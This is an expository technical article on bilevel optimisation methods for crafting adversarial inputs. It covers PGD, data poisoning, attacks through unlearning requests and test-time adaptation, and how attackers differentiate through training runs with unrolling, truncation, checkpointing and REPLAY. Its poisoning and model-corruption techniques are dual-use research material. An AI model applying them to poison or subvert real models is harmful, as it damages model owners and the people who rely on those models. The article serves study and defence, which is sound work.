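# Bilevel optimisation approaches to generating adversarial inputs

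## What makes an attack on a model a bilevel problem?

An adversarial input is data that someone has deliberately altered or chosen to make a machine-learning model fail. The most familiar example is a photograph that an image classifier mislabels because of changes too slight for a person to notice. That attacker works against a finished model. Other attackers work against a model that will change in response to what they submit. They plant examples in its training data, ask its operator to delete chosen data from it, or send it images that it will use to adjust itself. These attackers have to predict how the model will change. That change is usually the result of an optimisation, so the attacker's search becomes a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation is nested in another. *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, 2023) traces bilevel problems to Stackelberg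 games, in which a leader moves first, anticipating how a follower will respond.

### Attacking a model that stays fixed

A classifier has parameters (weights) $\theta$ and receives an input $x$ with correct label $y$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. An attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss when added to $x$. The perturbation needs a limit, because an attacker who could repaint the whole picture could trivially change its class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this limit, the perturbation budget, as a set $S$ of allowed perturbations. For images they use the $\ell_\infty$ ball, so no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, for instance 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This budget only roughly captures visual similarity, and they leave better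 measures to later work.

The standard attack under such a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big).$$

Each round begins with a backward pass through the model, which computes the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel. The attacker keeps only the sign of each slope and moves each pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel that has left the budget back within it. (The method is called "descent" because raising the loss lowers its negative.) A single round is the fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack.

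The PGD update does not change $\theta$, so the loss is a fixed function of the pixels. This function has many local peaks, but an attacker can follow its gradient without predicting how anyone else will respond. PGD therefore approximately solves a single-level problem.

PGD needs the gradient, and the attacker needs the weights to compute it. Researchers call this the white-box setting. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as full access to the model, enough to backpropagate through it. In the paper's black-box setting, the attacker doesn't know the weights or architecture and can only query the model's loss on chosen examples. Such an attacker can still estimate a slope by comparing the loss at two nearby inputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker can't inspect the victim model, so they compute the adversarial input on a surrogate model they can inspect and then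 use it on the victim. Usage varies, and Mądry and colleagues count transfer attacks as black-box attacks.

### Attacking a model that responds

Now let $\theta$ depend on $x$. The general bilevel attack is

$$\max_x \; F(x, \theta^*(x)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(x) \in \arg\min_\theta f(\theta, x).$$

The attacker's search over $x$ is the outer problem, and $F$ measures the harm done. The inner problem is the minimisation of $f$, which the attacker can influence only through $x$. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs has two terms:

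$$\frac{dF}{dx} = \nabla_x F + \left(\frac{d\theta^*}{dx}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta F.$$

This total is the hypergradient. The first term is the direct effect of $x$ on $F$ with $\theta$ held fixed, and it is the only term PGD computes. The second term is the indirect effect of $x$ through $\theta^*$, which is the rate at which $\theta^*$ changes with $x$ multiplied by the rate at which $F$ changes with $\theta^*$.

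For example, suppose a model is a single number $\theta$, which its owner fits to $n$ data points by least squares, so that $\theta^*$ is their average. An attacker controls one of the points, $x$, and wants to drive the average away from its true value $m$, so the attacker maximises $F = (\theta - m)^2$. Since $x$ does not appear in $F$, the direct term of the hypergradient is zero. The average moves by $1/n$ for each unit that $x$ moves, so the indirect term, and therefore the whole hypergradient, is $\frac{2}{n}(\theta^* - m)$. An attacker who treated $\theta$ as fixed would compute a gradient of zero and could not tell which way to move $x$.

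Attackers can target at least four kinds of inner process.

| Inner process | $x$, chosen by the attacker | $\theta$, which responds | $f$, minimised by the inner process | $F$, maximised by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Crafted training examples | Weights of the trained model | Training loss on clean and crafted data together | Loss on the inputs that the model should get wrong |
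| Unlearning | The data to be unlearned (forget set) | Weights after unlearning | Unlearning loss, for example minus the loss on the forget set | Loss on the data the model should still handle (retain set) |
| Adaptation during use | Malicious inputs in a batch of test data | Parameters after adaptation | Adaptation loss on the whole batch, for example the uncertainty of the predictions | Error on other people's inputs in the batch |
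| Another attack | The inner attack's starting point or update rule | The perturbation that the inner attack produces | Minus the loss of a surrogate model, within the budget | Loss of a different model on the perturbed input |

The training row covers data poisoning. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from evasion attacks, which perturb a trained model's inputs, and describe a bilevel family of poisoning attacks that can leave the labels of the altered examples unchanged. Machine unlearning, in the next row, updates a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on chosen data; Huang and colleagues use the unlearning request as the attack. For adaptation during use, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, explicitly write the attack as a bilevel problem, with the malicious images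 at the outer level and the model's update on the batch at the inner level. In the last row, the variable that responds, $\theta$, is itself a perturbation rather than the model's weights.

In every row, $F$ depends on $x$ only through $\theta$, as in the example of the average. The retain loss of Huang and colleagues contains none of the crafted images, and the image that Wu and colleagues want the model to misread belongs to another user and stays unaltered. The attack therefore relies entirely on the indirect term, although a direct term appears if the attacker adds, say, a penalty for visible changes to $x$. A perturbation budget also has a different purpose here. Wu and colleagues impose none in their main setting beyond requiring a valid image, because the attacker does not need to disguise a change to the target.

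White-box access also covers more here than for PGD, since the attacker must be able to predict the inner process as well as inspect the model. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the unlearning algorithm and holds part of the training data, though they also consider relaxing both assumptions. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's pre-adaptation weights and can read the other inputs in the batch, but never sees the training data.

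### Why min-max problems are easier

Adversarial training, the standard defence against perturbed inputs, also has two levels. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, the defender solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The roles are now reversed, with the defender choosing the weights in the outer problem and the attacker responding with a perturbation in the inner one. The more important difference is that both objectives now involve the same quantity, $L$, which the defender minimises and the attacker maximises. *Implicit Bilevel Optimization* (Alesiani, 2023) describes min-max problems as the special case of bilevel problems in which one objective is the negative of the other.

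That symmetry removes the indirect term. Suppose the attacker has no limit on $\delta$ and has found the exact maximum. At a smooth maximum the slope of $L$ with respect to $\delta$ is zero, so a small shift in $\delta$ does not change $L$ to first order, and the defender can ignore it. With a budget, the best $\delta$ often lies on the edge of $S$, where the slope is not zero. But from there $\delta$ can only move along the edge, which cannot raise the loss to first order because the starting point would then not have been the maximum.

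Danskin's theorem, which dates from 1967, makes this precise. Let $S$ be compact (for a budget, closed and bounded), and let $L$ be differentiable in $\theta$ with a gradient that is continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. Write $\phi(\theta)$ for the maximum of $L$ over $S$. Then the slope of $\phi$ in any direction $h$ is the largest value of $h^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y)$ over all maximisers $\delta^*$. If there is only one maximiser, $\phi$ is differentiable and

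$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y).$$

So the defender can run PGD and train on the perturbed image as if it were an ordinary example, without having to differentiate through the attack.

Real networks meet these conditions only approximately. Common components such as rectified linear units make the loss non-differentiable at some points, and PGD stops at local maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that the gradients remain usable in practice. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner solution is inexact. If that solution is far from optimal, the resulting step can mislead the defender. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) links this risk to the common practice of stopping the inner attack early.

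When there are several maximisers, the single gradient is replaced by a set of candidates, the convex hull of the gradients at all the maximisers (*Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs*, 2023). Mądry and colleagues had derived from Danskin's theorem that stepping against the gradient at any one maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. To see how the derivation can fail, suppose the loss is $\delta\theta$ with $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, so that the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$ every $\delta$ is a maximiser, and the gradient at $\delta = 1$ is 1. A step against that gradient takes $\theta$ below zero, so $|\theta|$ rises however short the step is.

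Adversarial training becomes a true bilevel problem when the attacker and defender pursue different objectives, and Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that they should. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is an upper bound on the classification error, so a defender can reduce errors by minimising it, but an attacker who maximises it may not cause any. Robey and colleagues compare two outputs of a classifier. The first spreads probability almost evenly over all classes but slightly favours the correct one. The second splits probability between two classes and slightly favours the wrong one. With 100 classes, the cross-entropy is about 4.6 for the first and about 0.7 for the second, so an attacker who maximises it prefers the first, even though the classification is correct. They instead have the attacker maximise the margin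 by which a wrong class beats the correct one, while the defender still minimises cross-entropy. The gradient of the defender's loss with respect to $\delta$ then need not be zero at the attacker's optimum, so Danskin's shortcut is no longer justified.

*Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2022) describes dependence on the indirect term as a "fingerprint" of bilevel optimisation. Its training method, Fast-BAT, keeps the term by giving the attacker a simplified objective that no longer exactly mirrors the defender's loss. Poisoning and the other attacks in the table depend on the indirect term without such a change, because training brings the slope of the *training* loss to zero but does not flatten the attacker's objective, which measures something else.

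### Why the exact problem is out of reach

Every outer step changes $x$, which changes the inner problem. A PGD attack of 100 steps takes 100 backward passes. An exact poisoning attack of 100 steps would require training 100 models to completion and computing, for each one, how the final weights would change if the poison were slightly different.

For a neural network, the inner problem is non-convex and has many valleys, which causes difficulties that more computing power would not remove. For example, $f(\theta, x) = (\theta^2 - 1)^2 - x\theta$ has one valley near $\theta = -1$ and another near $\theta = 1$ when $x$ is small. The left valley is deeper when $x$ is slightly negative and the right one when it is slightly positive. At $x = 0$ they are equally deep, so the minimiser $\theta^*$ is not unique. As $x$ passes zero, $\theta^*$ jumps from one valley to the other, so no hypergradient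 exists there. An attacker must then assume that the victim will end up in either the more harmful valley (the optimistic version) or the less harmful one (the pessimistic version).

Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, showed that two smooth levels can produce almost any outer objective, including ones with jumps. They also proved that the yes-or-no version of the problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard even when both levels are polynomials. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ is one level above NP and contains questions of the form "is there an $x$ such that for every $y$ some condition holds?" Chen, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization*, proved that even finding a point where the hypergradient is small can be intractable for a broad class of algorithms when the inner problem is convex but not strongly convex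 (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere). Most guarantees for bilevel algorithms assume strong convexity or a somewhat weaker substitute, but *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) notes that real problems do not always satisfy these assumptions. Constraints can cause difficulty even when the inner problem is strongly convex. Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues give an example in which a simple bound on the inner variable puts a kink in the solution, where the outer gradient is undefined. An inner attack with a perturbation budget has bounds of this kind.

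These worst-case theorems do not show that any particular network is hard to poison, and an attacker needs only a harmful $x$, which may be far from the best one. The victim does not find the global minimum either. *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems* (2025) objects that assuming otherwise credits the follower with unlimited computing power. In the two-valley example, ordinary gradient descent that starts on the left stays on the left for small positive $x$, wherever the exact solution lies. The exact formulation also fails to capture the purpose of an attack on another attack's starting point, because the starting point does not appear in $f$. The starting point matters only because the inner search stops early or settles on a local peak.

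Attackers therefore target the procedure the victim will run. They replace $\theta^*(x)$ with $\theta_K(x)$, the result of $K$ update steps from a known start, and can differentiate through those steps as one long computation, a technique called unrolling. This approximation is less accurate when the inner process is training a network, which takes many thousands of steps, because $K$ has to be far smaller. Wu and colleagues observe that most test-time adaptation methods take a single gradient step on each batch. The unlearning procedure that Huang and colleagues attack also takes a single step whenever the forget set holds fewer than 128 images, so in that case $K = 1$ reproduces it exactly.

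## How can an attacker differentiate through an optimisation run?

Take an inner process that consists of $K$ steps of gradient descent from a starting point $\theta_0$ that the attacker knows:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha \nabla_\theta f(\theta_k, x).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size of the inner process. The attacker can easily evaluate $F(x, \theta_K(x))$ for any $x$ by running these steps. To improve $x$, the attacker also needs $d\theta_K/dx$, the rate at which the final weights change with the crafted data. Unrolling computes this rate by applying the chain rule to every step.

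### From one step to the next

Differentiating both sides of the update with respect to $x$ gives

$$\frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{dx} = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2_{\theta\theta} f(\theta_k, x)\big)\frac{d\theta_k}{dx} - \alpha \nabla^2_{\theta x} f(\theta_k, x).$$

The Hessian $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} f$ describes how the inner gradient changes when the weights change. It matters because $x$ has already shifted $\theta_k$ through the earlier steps, so the current step starts from slightly different weights, where the gradient is slightly different. The mixed matrix $\nabla^2_{\theta x} f$ describes how the inner gradient changes when the data change and the weights are held fixed. It accounts for the direct effect of $x$ on the current weight update.

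Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, write the rule compactly. With $Z_k$ for $d\theta_k/dx$, $A_k$ for the matrix in brackets and $B_k$ for the last term (including its minus sign), it becomes

$$Z_{k+1} = A_k Z_k + B_k.$$

They developed it for tuning hyperparameters, the settings of a training run such as the learning rate, but the algebra is the same when $x$ is a poisoned image. If the optimiser keeps other running quantities, such as a momentum term, these join the weights in $\theta_k$. When $x$ has no influence on the starting point, $Z_0 = 0$ and the recursion expands to

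$$Z_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} A_{K-1} \cdots A_{k+1} B_k.$$

Each term is the direct effect of $x$ on one step's update, carried through all the later steps. The hypergradient is $\nabla_x F + Z_K^\top \nabla_\theta F$, evaluated at $\theta_K$.

For example, let $f = \frac12(\theta - x)^2$ and $F = \frac12\theta^2$, with $\theta_0 = 0$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $x = 1$ and two steps. The inner gradient is $\theta - x$, so the weight moves from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. The Hessian is 1 and the mixed derivative is $-1$, which makes $A_k = 0.5$ and $B_k = 0.5$ at every step. So $Z_1 = 0.5$ and $Z_2 = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75$. Since $\nabla_\theta F = \theta_2 = 0.75$, the hypergradient is $0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.5625$.

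This number is exact if the victim takes two steps. If the victim continued to the minimum, it would reach $\theta^* = x$ and the hypergradient would be 1. After $K$ steps the hypergradient is $(1 - 2^{-K})^2$, which is already 0.998 at $K = 10$. The error left after unrolling therefore depends on how closely $K$ steps match the victim's actual optimisation run.

### Why the unrolled problem is tractable

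Unrolling avoids the difficulties of working with the exact minimiser. With a fixed starting point, data order and sequence of $K$ updates, each $x$ produces exactly one $\theta_K$. If the updates are smooth, which for gradient descent means that $f$ has continuous second derivatives, $\theta_K$ also varies smoothly with $x$. In the earlier two-valley example, $\theta_K$ is differentiable even at $x = 0$, where the exact minimiser is not.

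Unrolling can also handle quantities that do not appear in $f$. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) allows the outer variable to set the inner starting point or step size. If $x$ is the starting point of another attack, $Z_0$ is the identity matrix and every $B_k$ is zero. In the worked example, changing $\theta_0$ by one unit moves $\theta_2$ by 0.25 and $\theta_{10}$ by about 0.001, and the influence disappears at convergence.

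### Forward and reverse accumulation

An attacker can compute the product of matrices in either direction. Forward accumulation runs the recursion for $Z_k$ alongside the inner process, so it can discard each $\theta_k$ after use and supply a usable gradient before the run has finished. But $Z_k$ has a row for every weight and a column for every number that the attacker controls, and a thousand colour images of 32 by 32 pixels contain about 3.07 million such numbers. Franceschi and colleagues show that the running time of forward accumulation grows in proportion to the number of columns. The method therefore suits tuning a learning rate but is impractical for crafting images.

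Reverse accumulation starts from the end. The attacker first completes the run and computes the vector $a_K = \nabla_\theta F$. Starting with $g = \nabla_x F$, the attacker then works from $k = K-1$ down to $k = 0$:

$$g \leftarrow g + B_k^\top a_{k+1}, \qquad a_k = A_k^\top a_{k+1}.$$

At the end, $g$ is the hypergradient. The calculation carries one vector, with one entry per weight, regardless of the number of pixels. It is ordinary backpropagation, with training steps in place of a network's layers. In the worked example, $a_2 = 0.75$. The last step contributes $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$ to $g$, and $a_1$ is also 0.375. The step before it contributes $0.5 \times 0.375 = 0.1875$, so the total is again 0.5625.

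### Products without matrices

The Hessian appears in both directions, but reverse accumulation needs only its product with a vector, because $A_k^\top a = a - \alpha \nabla^2_{\theta\theta} f \, a$. This avoids storing the full Hessian, which for a network with ten million weights has $10^{14}$ entries and would fill about 400 terabytes in 32-bit numbers.

To get a Hessian-vector product, the attacker computes the gradient $\nabla_\theta f$, takes its dot product with a constant vector $v$, and differentiates the result, without ever forming the Hessian. For $f = \theta_1^2\theta_2$, the gradient is $(2\theta_1\theta_2,\ \theta_1^2)$ and its dot product with $v$ is $2\theta_1\theta_2v_1 + \theta_1^2v_2$. Differentiating this with respect to the two weights gives $(2\theta_2v_1 + 2\theta_1v_2,\ 2\theta_1v_1)$, which is the Hessian times $v$. Differentiating the dot product with respect to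 $x$ instead gives the mixed product that the update of $g$ requires. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) describe an alternative that uses only ordinary gradients. It computes the gradient at $\theta$ and at a nearby point $\theta + hv$, subtracts the first from the second, and divides by the small number $h$.

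Backpropagating through a backward pass requires the intermediate results of both passes. Forward differentiation of a backward pass gives the same product with less memory, because it doesn't store the intermediate results of the inner backward pass. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) found in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* that every open-source implementation they checked used the first method, which needs more memory. They used the symmetry of the Hessian to rearrange the calculation, and cut memory use more than tenfold and running time by up to 25% in meta-learning tasks.

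### The memory problem

Reverse accumulation uses $\theta_{K-1}$ first and $\theta_0$ last, while the inner process produces them in the opposite order. The obvious solution is to store them all, but Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) pointed out in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* that a one-gigabyte model updated tens of thousands of times would leave tens of terabytes of history. Automatic differentiation by default also stores the result of every arithmetic operation, which takes even more memory. According to Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, that approach takes terabytes even for a toy classifier of handwritten digits. Storing only the weights after each step, and recomputing the intermediate results one step at a time, takes much less memory.

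The table compares the ways of reducing this burden. It combines the analysis by Shaban et al. with the figures that Maclaurin et al. and Engstrom et al. give for their own methods. Here $p$ is the number of weights, $d$ is the number of values the attacker controls, $K$ is the number of inner steps, $c$ is the time each step takes, $s$ is the number of steps kept in truncation, and $b$ is a setting of REPLAY. The table omits constant factors.

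| Method | Time | Memory | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward accumulation | $cdK$ | $pd$, or about $p$ if the columns are computed one by one | Yes |
| Reverse, storing every state | $cK$ | $pK$ | Yes |
| Truncation to the last $s$ steps | $cs$ | $ps$ | No |
| Reversing the updates | $cK$ | $p$, plus a fraction of a bit per weight per step | Yes, for momentum with stored remainders |
| Checkpoints every $\sqrt K$ steps | $cK$, about twice the plain reverse time | $p\sqrt K$ | Yes |
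| REPLAY | $cK(1 + \log_b K)$ | $pb\log_b K$ | Yes |

### Truncation

The simplest way to reduce computation is to stop the backward sweep early. In the worked example, an attacker who backpropagates through only the last step gets 0.375 instead of 0.5625. The estimate has the right sign but is a third too small, because it omits the effect of $x$ on the weight in the first step.

This bias fades quickly when the inner problem is well behaved. Suppose $f$ is strongly convex in $\theta$ with constant $\mu$, and the step size is small enough for stable descent. Shaban and colleagues prove that the error is then at most

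$$\frac{(1-\alpha\mu)^s}{\alpha\mu}\,\|\nabla_\theta F\|\,\max_k\|B_k\|,$$

where the maximum covers the omitted steps. With $s = 1$ the bound is 0.375 in the worked example, and the true error is 0.1875. The important quantity is $1 - \alpha\mu$. At 0.5, seven steps are enough to reduce $(1 - \alpha\mu)^s$ below 1%. At 0.99, the same reduction takes 459 steps. *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) stresses the other side of this exponential: each further cut in $s$ multiplies the possible bias. It proposes forward differentiation along random directions instead, which gives a noisy estimate that is correct on average.

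A biased gradient can still be useful if it points uphill. Shaban and colleagues prove that even one step of backpropagation can lead to a point where the true hypergradient is zero, if the inner problem is locally strongly convex and $F$ does not depend directly on $x$. Attacks on responsive models usually meet the condition on $F$. The proof also needs each $B_k$ to have full rank, in a sense that requires $x$ to have at least as many dimensions as $\theta$. An attacker with a handful of images and a large network falls far short of this requirement, though Shaban and colleagues conjecture that it can be relaxed when $s$ is greater than one. In their experiments on hyperparameter tuning and meta-learning, truncation usually performed about as well as full backpropagation in half the time.

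The case $s = 1$ also appears in image reconstruction. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) calls it Jacobian-free backpropagation, because the calculation uses the last $B$ but none of the matrices $A$.

Truncation has another problem in poisoning, because training usually processes the data in small batches. With 50,000 images in batches of 125, each image is used in one step out of every 400. Backpropagating through only the last 20 steps would give a gradient of zero for about 95% of the poisoned images, since they do not appear in those steps. Truncation is better suited to inner processes that use $x$ in every step.

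### Reversing the updates

Instead of storing the earlier weights, an attacker might recover them by running the inner process backwards. Maclaurin and colleagues did this for gradient descent with momentum, in which a velocity $v$ accumulates past gradients:

$$v_{k+1} = \gamma v_k - (1-\gamma)\nabla_\theta f(\theta_k, x), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha v_{k+1}.$$

Given the final weights and velocity, an attacker can subtract $\alpha v_{k+1}$ from the weights to recover $\theta_k$. The attacker can then recompute the gradient at $\theta_k$ and use it to undo the velocity update. Each reverse step alternates with one step of the backward sweep.

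Reversing gradient descent with momentum works perfectly in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it "fails utterly", in the words of Maclaurin and colleagues. Multiplying the velocity by $\gamma$, say 0.9, loses its last digits because the computer stores a fixed number of places. Each reverse step divides by 0.9, which enlarges the resulting error by 11%, or by a factor of about $10^{45}$ over a thousand steps. The loss of information is inherent in optimisation, which leads many different starting points to the same end.

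The method stores only the information lost when the velocity is multiplied by $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the velocity is a whole number, halving it loses one binary digit, and keeping that digit makes the step reversible. For other values of $\gamma$, the method packs the remainders into a shared buffer, which takes $\log_2(1/\gamma)$ bits per weight per step on average. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is about 0.15 bits instead of the usual 32, or roughly 200 times less.

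Muñoz-González and colleagues brought the idea to data poisoning in 2017, under the name back-gradient descent. Their algorithm trains a model for $T$ steps of plain gradient descent and keeps only the final weights. Then, for each step in reverse, it

1. updates the gradient with respect to the poisoned example, using a mixed second-derivative product;
2. updates the gradient with respect to the weights, using a Hessian-vector product;
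3. steps the weights back by adding $\alpha$ times the current gradient.

They stopped the inner training early, after 60 to 200 steps depending on the model, and used the result to poison small classifiers, including neural networks.

They describe gradient descent with a fixed step size as exactly reversible, but Engstrom and colleagues disagree, and the worked example supports the objection. The forward step from $\theta_1$ used the gradient at $\theta_1$, but only $\theta_2$ is available in reverse, so the reverse step must use the gradient there. From $\theta_2 = 0.75$ it gives $0.75 + 0.5 \times (-0.25) = 0.625$, while the true $\theta_1$ is 0.5. Solving an equation for $\theta_1$ would give the right answer but take more computation. The hypergradient is still correct in this example because the second derivatives are the same everywhere. In a neural network they vary, and the error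 affects all the earlier terms. The error is small when the steps are small, which may explain why the method worked over short runs. Engstrom and colleagues add that the exact version with momentum needs a number format that large-scale training does not support.

### Recomputing from checkpoints

An attacker who fixes the order of the data and every other source of randomness can recover any lost $\theta_k$ by rerunning the inner process from an earlier saved state. The classic scheme saves a checkpoint every $\sqrt K$ steps. For each segment, starting with the last, the attacker reruns the inner process from the checkpoint, stores the states of that segment, backpropagates through them and deletes them. With 10,000 steps, the attacker stores about 100 checkpoints and 100 temporary states at a time, instead of 10,000 states. The reruns add roughly the computation of one extra training run.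 In 2015, Maclaurin and colleagues still considered this too much memory for large networks.

Engstrom and colleagues' REPLAY algorithm applies the same idea recursively. It splits the run into $b$ segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It then splits the last segment into $b$ smaller segments, and continues until it reaches a stretch of $b$ consecutive states. After backpropagating through that stretch, it deletes those states and moves to the preceding stretch.

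With eight states, $\theta_0$ to $\theta_7$, and $b = 2$, the attacker trains from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_7$ but keeps only $\theta_0$, $\theta_4$, $\theta_6$ and $\theta_7$. The backward sweep uses $\theta_7$ and $\theta_6$, which the attacker can then delete. The attacker next recomputes $\theta_5$ by training one step from $\theta_4$. For the first half of the run, the attacker goes back to $\theta_0$, replays two steps to $\theta_2$ and one more to $\theta_3$, and later replays one step from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$. The procedure takes 12 training steps instead of 7 and never holds more than four states at once.

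Engstrom and colleagues describe this structure as a lazy $b$-ary tree. The leaves are the states in order, and the children of each node are evenly spaced states within its segment. The tree is "lazy" because the algorithm computes a node only when the backward sweep reaches it. The tree has $\log_b K$ levels. Each level holds at most $b$ states at a time, and recreating all the states of one level takes at most one training run. Memory therefore grows as $b\log_b K$, and the total work, excluding the backward sweep, is at most about $1 + \log_b K$ training runs.

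The setting $b$ trades memory against time. For a run with 16,384 states, $b = 128$ gives two levels, stores at most 256 states and takes about as much computation as three training runs. With $b = 2$, there are 14 levels, at most 28 stored states and at most 15 training runs' worth of computation. If each state takes a gigabyte, storing every state would take 16 terabytes, compared with at most 256 gigabytes for $b = 128$ and 28 gigabytes for $b = 2$.

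Engstrom and colleagues used REPLAY on models with up to two billion parameters and on runs of thousands of steps. Other researchers have since used it outside security, for instance in *GUILD* (2026), to estimate how individual demonstrations affect a policy trained by imitation. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) say it needs computing resources comparable to those needed for training. Engstrom and colleagues are more cautious, noting that differentiating a backward pass takes two to three times as many operations as the backward pass alone, that their code needs 32-bit arithmetic, and that the specialised software that speeds up ordinary training does not yet support these operations.

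REPLAY also has to run again for each outer objective. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to explain thousands of predictions one by one, which is the case Chen and colleagues address. Because differentiation is linear, an attacker can add up the losses on all the targeted inputs and differentiate the sum in a single replay.

### Exact gradients that do not help

Even with the memory problem solved, the product $A_{K-1}\cdots A_{k+1}$ can make the influence of early steps vanish or grow. In a direction where $f$ has curvature $h$, each factor multiplies a disturbance by $1 - \alpha h$. With moderate upward curvature, this multiplier is less than 1 in size, so the influence vanishes, as in the worked example, where it halves at each step. Where the loss curves downwards, or so steeply upwards that $\alpha h$ exceeds 2, the multiplier is larger than 1 in size and the influence grows.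 A neural network's loss can have both kinds of direction at once.

A gradient that has grown this way may be mathematically correct but misleading. Maclaurin and colleagues trained a small network for 50 steps at different learning rates and plotted the final loss. At high learning rates the training became chaotic, and the slope at one point gave no information about the shape of the curve a short distance away. They therefore started with small learning rates and stopped the outer search when the hypergradient began to grow.

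Engstrom and colleagues met the same problem on a larger scale. When they applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, the hypergradients (they call them metagradients) were often infinite and generally useless for optimisation. They concluded that the training procedure had to change, and aimed for a property they call metasmoothness, which means roughly that the effect of changing $x$ varies gradually with $x$.

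The idea comes from a standard result about gradient descent. If the gradient of a function changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, a step of size $1/\beta$ against the gradient is certain to lower the function, unless the gradient is already zero. Checking this for every possible $x$ is impossible, so Engstrom and colleagues test it along one random direction $v$. They train three models, on data $x$, $x + hv$ and $x + 2hv$ for a small $h$. For each weight $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be its change between the first two models, $\Delta'_i$ its change between the last two, and $r_i$ the size of its total change from the first model to the third. The empirical metasmoothness is

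$$\hat S = \sum_i \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}\,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta_i)\,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta'_i).$$

A weight that rises twice or falls twice counts as $+1$, and one that reverses direction counts as $-1$. Weights that move further overall count for more, and the score lies between $-1$ and $1$. Computing it does not require hypergradients, so errors in REPLAY cannot distort it.

They used this score to compare versions of a training procedure for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs. Wider layers helped, as did shrinking the network's final outputs and normalising values before each non-linear function instead of after it. Their final procedure also replaces max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values, with an average. The Adam optimiser divides by a square root, whose slope is infinite at zero, so they add a small constant under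 the root to keep the slope finite.

The changes slightly reduced accuracy, but the score predicted well whether gradient steps on $x$ would raise the validation loss, which is the aim of a poisoning attack. However, the score covers only one direction from one starting point, and finding a smooth procedure takes trial and error over a fixed list of changes.

The attacker's model must also be metasmooth, but the victim has no reason to train for metasmoothness. In effect, the attacker differentiates through a smoothed surrogate and transfers the result to the victim's model. Engstrom and colleagues found that images poisoned this way still did substantial damage under standard training, though less than under the smoothed procedure.

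### How long a run can be

REPLAY's gradients may be useful over fewer steps than it can process. In the largest data-selection experiment of Engstrom and colleagues, training lasted 3,125 steps, but the quantities they optimised entered the loss only at step 2,800. The chain of derivatives that determined the answer therefore covered the last 325 steps. In their language-model fine-tuning experiment, it covered about 150. Their poisoning attack is a harder test because the poisoned images are used throughout training.

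Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested much longer chains. They used a method from Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025), which uses hypergradients to predict how removing some of the training data would change a model. They trained a language model with 86 million parameters for 30,518 steps, removed random subsets of the data, retrained, and compared the results with the predictions. During the backward sweep, the gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Over the whole run, this growth compounded to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, which is beyond the range of 32-bit numbers, and 44.7% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined.

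Clipping the gradient during the sweep made every score finite but did not make the scores informative. Their rank correlation with the retraining results was 0.22 for one random seed and 0.17 for another, neither significantly different from zero. Damping the optimiser's updates more strongly did not solve the problem either, because the model then answered none of 200 test problems, compared with 189 before.

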